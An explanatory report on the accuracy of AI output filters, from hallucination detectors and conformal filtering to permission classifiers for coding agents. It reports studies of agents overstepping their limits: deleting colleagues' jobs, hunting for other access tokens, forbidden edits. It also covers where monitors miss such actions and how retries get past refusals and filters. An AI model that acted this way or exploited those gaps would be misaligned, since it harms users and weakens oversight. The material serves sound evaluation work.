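Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets using the same procedure. On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66, depending on which of four small open models wrote the answers. Perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model gave its own words, scored 0.67 to 0.76 and needed only one answer. *OpenHalDet* sampled five answers instead of the ten used in the 2024 experiment and included other kinds of question, so it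 wasn't an exact repeat.

The task affected scores at least as much as the choice of detector. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models, while the best detectors on an agent's calls to software tools, classifiers that read the model's internal signals, scored 0.88 to 0.93.

Obeso and colleagues also used internal signals, training probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. When the training also made small changes to the model, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.90. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%, so the probes probably learned some of Claude's mistakes.

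### Removing claims until a target is met

An operator can't tell from either method how many errors will remain. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) calculate how strict the filter has to be to meet the operator's target, such as 80% of answers with no false claims. They guarantee that rate using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases.

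Suppose an operator has nine past answers in which people have checked every claim. The filter scores each claim by how many of five new answers to the same question also contain it. For each past answer, the operator finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. Suppose the nine cut-offs, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

With *n* checked answers and a permitted share *α* of answers with errors, the operator uses the cut-off in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth cut-off is 4. If a new question resembles the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the nine old cut-offs, so there is at least an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth.

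The filter now receives a short biography with eight claims and keeps those that appear in at least four of the five fresh answers.

| Claim | Fresh answers that contain it | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 5 | Yes | Kept |
| She was born in 1931 | 4 | Yes | Kept |
| She studied in Glasgow | 4 | Yes | Kept |
| She ran a dye laboratory | 3 | Yes | Removed |
| She won a national medal | 3 | No | Removed |
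| She held two patents | 2 | Yes | Removed |
| She wrote a textbook | 2 | Yes | Removed |
| She died in 1998 | 1 | No | Removed |

The filter removes both false claims, but also three of the six true ones, a false positive rate of 50% per claim. With a target of 60%, the cut-off would be 3, and the filter would keep the true claim about the dye laboratory but also the false one about the medal. With a target of 90%, it would keep only "She was a chemist". With nine checked answers, the filter can guarantee a target above 90% only by returning nothing. A 99% target needs at least 99 checked answers.

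Losses in practice can be similar. Mohri and Hashimoto filtered biographies written by GPT-4. Removing about half of all claims, true and false, raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. One answer described four people called John Estes, and the filtered version mentioned only the blues guitarist. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. Each test used 50 questions.

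The guarantee holds on average over all questions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may not hold evenly across topics. A filter could meet an 80% target overall while doing much worse on medical questions. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the checked ones. Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material.

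An empty answer also counts as free of errors, so a filter can meet its target by removing the whole answer. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets, many answers were empty or too sparse to be useful. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in systems that search for documents in several stages. An operator should therefore check both how many filtered answers are free of errors and how many still address the question.

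### Recall and false positives in recent tests

Published results are hard to compare because detectors described in the same terms often do different jobs. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, notes that some detectors judge a whole answer, while others judge each claim or mark the exact words that are wrong. Many tests also report only a summary score such as AUROC, though a few give both recall and the false positive rate.

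*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers and found that 20 (1.7%) made false claims about the papers. These were human errors, but a filter would check an AI-written review in the same way. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested an automatic detector on only 50 human-labelled samples of financial text. Obeso and colleagues tested their web-search checker by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages.

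| Detector | Material | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Scientific reviews | 85% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | Scientific reviews | 100% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | Scientific reviews | 95% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Scientific reviews | 100% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | Names, dates and similar details | 80.6% | 15.8% |
| Detector for financial text | Implied claims | 54.3% | 12.0% |

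Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 reviews and was right about 17 of them. The trained version of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, found all 20 errors in the test but flagged 272 reviews. Opus's result shows that a capable model can find factual errors with very few false positives when the evidence is available. Because the test had only 20 errors, Opus's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

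Training Qwen3-32B on planted errors raised its recall and lowered its false positive rate, but most of its flags were still wrong. Experts inspected 200 of its flags on a larger set of reviews and confirmed only 11. In one of the confirmed errors, a reviewer asked why the authors had chosen a threshold of 0.5, but the paper gave the threshold as 0.2.

Lin and colleagues also tested four ready-made fact-checking systems on reviews with planted errors. The systems did little better than chance at identifying which reviews contained an error. Their developers built them for general text, but a claim in a review may depend on evidence from several sections of a long technical paper. Reviews also mix facts with opinions, and the systems often confused legitimate criticism with false claims.

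The financial detector's recall depended on how obvious the error was. It missed only 1.1% of overt errors, but 46.6% of errors in which the size of a figure had no basis in the source and 45.7% of unsupported claims that the text only implied. Eight of its nine false positives on implied claims involved faithful paraphrases of the source. The annotators agreed only moderately about which implied claims were unsupported, so some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

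The web-search checker's 15.8% false-alarm rate applies to each name or date. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag something in 82% of answers with ten correct details. A filter with this error rate could mark doubtful details for the user, but blocking every flagged answer would be impractical.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a benchmark published in November 2026, found that current language models can detect some factual errors but still have trouble identifying which words are wrong and how to correct them. Step-by-step reasoning, web search and extra training all helped somewhat.

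### Drug names in safety reports

Factual errors are easier to filter when they have a recognisable form. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes filters built for a language model that translated the drug company GSK's reports of suspected side effects from Japanese into English. A wrong drug name could mislead a safety investigation, so the researchers treated it as an error that should never get through.

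Their filter searches the original report and the translation for every name in GSK's drug dictionary, treating a brand name and the matching generic name as the same drug. If a drug is named in only one of the two texts, the model has probably invented, omitted or mistranslated the name, so the filter sends the case for automatic correction or human review.

In a random sample of 20 cases, the filter caught every invented drug name that experts had identified. That is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to show that the filter never misses one. Experts found some kind of drug-name error in 59% of the 210 translations they reviewed, and the filter can't catch all of these errors. It looks for exact matches, so it missed a misspelt name when the translation also contained the correct spelling. It would also pass a translation that swapped two drugs, since both names would still appear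 in both texts.

The same method worked less well for the names of side effects. Many of these had no match even in human translations, perhaps because they contain ordinary words that can be translated in several ways. Some of the human translations contained mistakes, but a filter that stopped every report with an unmatched term would probably delay many good ones.

Hakim and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was about each word, hoping to direct reviewers to doubtful passages. The more accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty, the opposite of what a filter needs. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure did not group answers by meaning, so it may partly have reflected the many ways of phrasing a correct translation.

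### Why no filter can be perfect

Better filters can reduce factual errors, but for some rules no filter can be perfect. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) published a proof of this in November in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model could produce any finite text, a computer program can block every forbidden output and allow every other output only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for any text whether the rule forbids it.

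The main argument is that a perfect filter would itself be an algorithm for deciding the rule, because anyone could give it a text and see whether it passes. If the filter also needs to see the user's prompt, the algorithm can search through possible prompts until it finds one that leads the model to produce the text. So if no algorithm can decide the rule, no filter can be perfect, not even a very capable language model.

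A rule against false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. This follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements about whole numbers without also listing false ones.

Rules about what a program does when it runs have the same problem. For any program P, someone can write a second program that runs P without doing anything else and then, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. The second program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A filter that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

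For an undecidable rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many acceptable texts.

Filters can still be useful, because those texts may almost never come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and blocks acceptable outputs as rarely as the operator likes. The filter allows only the outputs on a list, which must include enough of the acceptable outputs that are likely to occur. No general method can produce such lists for an undecidable rule, but because the lists exist, the theorem sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use.

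Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle, though it may be impossible to build in practice. Some narrower rules are easy to enforce exactly. A filter can always detect a banned phrase, and if a program is certain to finish within a known number of steps, the filter can test it by running it. A monitor that can see and stop every action a program takes doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

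The errors in the tests above have more ordinary causes. Anyone with the paper can check whether it sets a threshold of 0.2. Filters get such facts wrong because they don't have the document, look at the wrong passage or misread it, and engineers can reduce all three problems. The theorem matters most when a law or contract requires a system never to produce a false statement or harmful code. Amer and colleagues recommend that such requirements state what error rate is acceptable for a particular kind of use.

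### False positives compared with narrower filters

Filters for factual errors usually block more acceptable output than filters for narrow, recognisable kinds of content. OpenAI's Sora 2 filters blocked at most 5.4% of harmless output in any category, while the factual detectors in the table, apart from Claude Opus 4.7, had false positive rates of 12% to 33%. These rates are measured over different units, such as videos, reviews and single names, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

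How well a filter works depends less on its subject than on whether it has the evidence to judge the output. GSK's drug-name filter checks facts, but it needs only two texts and a dictionary. Anthropic's biology filter looks for a recognisable subject, yet it blocked many harmless requests because the text alone often doesn't show why someone is asking. Developers can therefore expect fewer false positives if they give the filter the source and have it check only names, figures or citations, rather than whether a whole answer is true.

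## How well do filters stop an agent's unintended actions?

An agent's command can do harm as soon as it runs, so coding agents have usually asked the user before running most commands. That protects users only if they read the requests, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. Many people turned the requests off. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a filter that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, and outside researchers have since tested both.

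### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released its filter, auto mode, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page, it is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions. Each action that the agent proposes goes through up to three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do commands that the user has approved in advance, although auto mode suspends any approval broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
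2. Most edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

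The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if they stated that a file belonged to the agent. It left out the results mainly because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

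This also withholds facts the classifier sometimes needs. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also blocks some forced deletions if the folder's name appears only in earlier results, which it can't read. Anthropic lets the agent get past this block by writing out the full path, so that the classifier can judge the real target.

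Anthropic designed auto mode around incidents its own staff had with agents, including two in which the agent was overeager. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been a colleague's. In the other, an agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task, so it began searching settings files for other access tokens, which somebody might have issued for different work.

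### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage overturns about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags on overeager actions. Anthropic accepted the loss of those correct flags because a filter that blocked one acceptable action in twelve would interrupt almost every session.

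The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this test set, so the 6.6% may be too favorable.

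The 0.4% false positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but it describes the work of one company's employees. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 actions were acceptable. If it counted every block as a mistake, the true rate is somewhat lower. Most blocks could still be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of the blocks made by a filter with these error rates would be correct.

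In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included at least one block, whether correct or mistaken. This gives some idea of how often users notice blocks.

### Why the classifier misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous deletion or change to a shared system but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that single approval as covering later actions too.

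Danger is easier to judge than consent because it is often visible in the command. A force-push overwrites history no matter who asked for it, but the scope of "clean up" depends on what the user meant. This may also explain why the second stage misses more. A model reconsidering a flag has to look for signs of consent, and almost any session contains a sentence that could be mistaken for consent.

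Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It considers the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than reading every request carefully.

### How people compare

Few people seem to read every request carefully. According to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of requests by August. They look more closely at some things, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

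To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

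| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's blocking rate stayed about the same.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Somebody approving a command on a company's live database has more reason to read it. The study may also make the classifier look better than it is. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. The classifier had missed 17% of those real actions in March,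 compared with 11% of the commands here.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate from the same sessions. Willison accepts that a filter is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database.

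Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These figures are more realistic than the tester study's, but harder to interpret, because the shares depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode led to six serious accidents in 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the accidents. The shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no accidents. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many it graded, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

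Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems, which would raise their accident rate regardless of the filter. Assigning the mode at random would solve this problem, and counting harm in a random sample of all sessions would solve the problem with flagging.

The auto mode filter has prevented some serious accidents. In one long session at Anthropic, it blocked Claude when Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the filter blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control.

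### Rules that override the user

Since consent is what the classifier judges worst, hard denies leave it out of the decision. The settings guide from Anthropic gives the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A soft deny blocks the action unless an exception or the user's consent lifts the block.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
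4. An explicit request from the user lifts any remaining soft deny, but only if it describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is enough, and "clean up the repo" is not.

The only built-in hard deny blocks sending sensitive data to outsiders. Organisations can add their own, and individual developers can't remove them. A soft deny protects an organisation less, because any developer can add an allow rule that overrides it.

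Hard denies prevent the most common kind of miss because they don't let a vague sentence count as permission. They also block some actions that the user wants. Someone with a good reason to send a confidential file to an outside partner has to do it outside auto mode. That restriction is reasonable for leaks, which nobody can undo, but it would be too strict for deletions, which are a routine part of programming.

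A hard deny can still fail if the classifier doesn't recognise the action. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule that the software applies before the classifier runs. These rules match the text of a command, so they also miss some actions. For example, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match a push command with an option between the two words.

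Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to push code until they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks actions it would normally allow. But it rereads the conversation each time, so it may miss the user's instruction if Claude Code has shortened a long session to save space.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local programs, but can't reach the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for actions that need access beyond the sandbox. A second agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effects, then approves or denies it. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this agent also receives shortened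 results of earlier commands and can look things up itself.

In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If the staff were always right, Auto-review's false positive rate was 0.9%. The staff probably approved some requests without reading them, so a few of the denials may have been correct. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

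Auto-review's miss rate for overeager actions, 9.7%, isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI used invented cases, which may be easier to recognise than the real ones Anthropic collected. The false positive rates aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review's denials make up 0.07% of all actions.

Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox, where the agent can still ruin the user's own files. Auto mode has a similar gap because it lets through most edits in the project folder.

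### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

That gap had a large effect in the first independent test of auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, called AmPermBench. Each request had a clear aim but left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

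The agent made 253 changes. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the changes that the answer key forbade (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of all the changes, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never received. Many of these edits happened when the agent had to clean up old build files. The command-line program for the job was missing, so the agent edited the underlying records directly, which had the same effect as running the program.

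Even on the 160 changes that it did judge, the classifier did no better than chance. It blocked 29.7% of the forbidden changes and 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that a person had recognised as going too far. AmPermBench is a stress test made up entirely of requests with unclear limits, and its answer key settles questions the requests leave open. The share of ordinary requests that are equally vague is unknown. If that share is small, the 81% has little bearing on everyday use.

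A follow-up study shows that much of the failure came from missing information. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent. The filters missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. Of the 143 forbidden actions in total, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this.

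The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They ran the filters on the same actions with and without that sentence.

| Filter | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
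| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three filters. However, the Claude Code figures come from only 24 forbidden actions, and its verdicts varied between runs. With the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of those actions in three runs.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so a filter that can't read earlier results can't determine whose job it is. In a separate test that put the same questions to several models, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations, and stating the limits didn't reduce that rate. Adding the results of earlier commands reduced it to 4%. Anthropic's decision to withhold those results therefore makes forbidden cancellations harder to catch.

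Codex's Auto-review rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or incorrect ones.

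### Clear instructions also change the agent

Telling the agents their limits helped even more than the filters did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts.

*Overeager Coding Agents* found the same pattern with no filter in place. On a set of harmless tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1%, but in none when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to. The agent's design also mattered. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model. Three agents that ask less often, including Claude Code, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs.

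Agents usually guess when they aren't given clear limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, with all requests for confirmation switched off. The versions varied in how clearly the request named the action and its target, and in whether it involved a shared or live system. In 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and model, the agents changed the wrong thing or changed more than they should have. Vague targets caused most of the changes to the wrong thing. The agents were hardly more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect a live system. This weakness in the agents makes the filter's work harder, because the vaguest requests produce the most doubtful actions and also give the filter the least information for judging them.

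### Harm hidden inside a script

Even a clear request can lead to an accident that the agent's command doesn't show. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent runs "make clean && make", the standard command for this. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove only the build files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another.

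The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command caused hidden damage of this kind, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without a filter. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A language model then judges this record against the user's request. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. Caper left damage in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. When the same model judged the commands without the record, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because it could not check whether a suspicious command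 did any harm.

Harm occurred in 19.7% of a broader set of 682 tasks with no filter, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic ships it. The agent without a filter also ran in different software, which may account for part of the difference. Of the 682 tasks, 275 involved planted instructions, which aren't accidents.

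In the fairest comparison, the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models. Harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and on the hidden-damage tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Trying a command first works only if its effects stay inside the copy. Nobody can take back an email or a payment, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, which prevents some commands from finishing.

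### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* looked for accidents by these agents, starting with ordinary tasks from an existing test. A language model reworded each request slightly so that it stayed harmless and realistic but was more likely to go wrong. If the agent did no harm, the model revised the wording based on what had happened, up to ten times.

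In one case, an agent had to set up a restricted account for remote access to a computer, but it turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack. Vague requests to clean up were another common cause of unintended actions, as they were with coding agents.

The researchers kept only tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had completed five times without harm when given the original wording. Rewording still led it to cause harm from 72.5% of the starting points that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. About one starting point in ten led to harm that an automatic grader rated high or critical. People who checked a sample of the grader's positive verdicts agreed with about 80% of them.

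These percentages measure how often a determined search finds an accident, so the rate in normal use should be far lower. But when the researchers tried 117 of the successful requests three times each on seven agents not used in the search, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. Several agents therefore share the same weaknesses, and a user could run into one by chance.

The study didn't test any filters. A filter that reads only commands would have little information about what a click will do, because that depends on what is on the screen at the time.

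## What should happen when a filter fires?

The response to a flagged output largely determines *C*, the harm of a false positive, so an operator can often reduce that harm without changing the filter's threshold.

| Response | If the output was bad | If the output was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | The user loses a good answer |
| Try again | The user probably gets a good answer | The user waits a little longer |
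| Remove the faulty part | The user keeps the rest | The user loses something true or useful |
| Warn | The user may rely on it anyway | The user may distrust a good answer |
| Ask the user | The user can stop it | The user answers a needless question |
| Hand over to another model | That model may do better or worse | The user may get a weaker answer |

A system can respond in more than one way. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant that answers questions about academic policy. The assistant corrects minor violations in its draft answers and rejects drafts with major ones. Strict rules can also block a valid question because it contains a forbidden term, so in those cases the assistant offers guidance instead of only refusing. This adds about 150 milliseconds. The designers have not yet tested whether users find it helpful.

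Claude Code can give part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. A filter reviews the subagent's actions after the subagent finishes. If the filter flags something, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's report and still delivers the report. This preserves good work that was flagged by mistake, but a correct warning helps only if the main agent heeds it.

### How much a second attempt helps

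The hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate blocks 1.79% of first answers at a base error rate of 1%. The system could refuse those requests, or have the model answer again and check the new answer, much as MinTox runs a second translation. If the two attempts are independent, the filter blocks both on about 0.03% of requests (0.0179 × 0.0179).

| Per 10,000 requests | Good answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
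|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse | 9,801 | 20 | 179 |
| Try once more, then refuse | 9,976 | 20 | 3 |

About 0.2% of delivered answers are wrong whether the filter refuses or retries, because second answers go through the same filter as first ones. Refusing leaves users with fewer good answers than having no filter, while retrying leaves them with more. Retrying also means writing and checking 179 extra answers.

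These figures change if the same harmless request trips the filter every time. Suppose the filter blocks every good answer to 1% of requests, perhaps because of an alarming word in the subject, and never blocks a good answer to the rest. Its false positive rate is still 1%, and it still blocks 1.79% of first answers. But a retry leaves about 1% of requests blocked, roughly 30 times as many as in the earlier case. The retry succeeds for nearly all the requests where the model had made an error but for almost none of the false positives, and ten more retries would hardly change that.

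A model can repeat its error when it retries. If it gives the same wrong answer in different words, and the filter has an 80% chance of catching each version, allowing one retry raises the error's chance of getting through from 20% to 36%.

Real checkers fall between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker of mathematics answers. A small Qwen model answered each question eight times, and the checker's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Eight answers therefore gave as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Errors repeated most when the checker had to interpret notation such as a fraction or a square root, and least when answers differed only in formatting. If the false positives of the filter above were equally correlated, one retry would leave about 0.5% of requests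 blocked.

A system can also give the model feedback on what to fix. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a design for a medical chatbot, scores each answer for clinical safety risk and invented facts. If either score is too high, the model rewrites the answer using comments from both evaluators. After three failed rewrites, the chatbot refuses and may suggest seeing a healthcare professional. In one example, "take aspirin for your headache" becomes a more tentative answer that encourages the patient to consult a clinician. If aspirin was good advice, the patient loses it without seeing a refusal, and a count of blocked answers would miss this false positive.

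### Why retries help a misuser

Automatic retries suit accidental errors because the user wants a good answer and a fresh attempt will usually produce one. But someone misusing the model wants the output that the filter is meant to block, and each retry gives them another chance to get it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the filter, nine automatic retries raise the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 89%.

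Repeating a request can get past even a model's own refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each with varying random seeds and settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different results across attempts, for example a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. Some of this variation came from the language model that labelled the answers, and larger models may be more consistent.

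Some deployed misuse filters are also inconsistent. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, a provider's safety filter flagged 43 runs in OpenAI's Codex, though other attempts at the same tasks were not flagged. Codex automatically reconnected and tried again, and 25 of the flagged runs finished. These were benchmark tasks, so the retries probably allowed legitimate work to continue, but an attacker could also benefit from retries.

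Anthropic's filters seem more consistent. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. That protects well against persistent misusers, but it also means that a legitimate user can't expect to get past a false positive by trying again.

### What coding agents do after a denial

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that a false positive therefore requires a single retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative. The reason is usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*.

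If the filter denies three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic originally had unattended runs end at this point, since nobody was there to answer. Now the agent keeps working without the blocked action. The change keeps mistaken blocks from ending long jobs, but it removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

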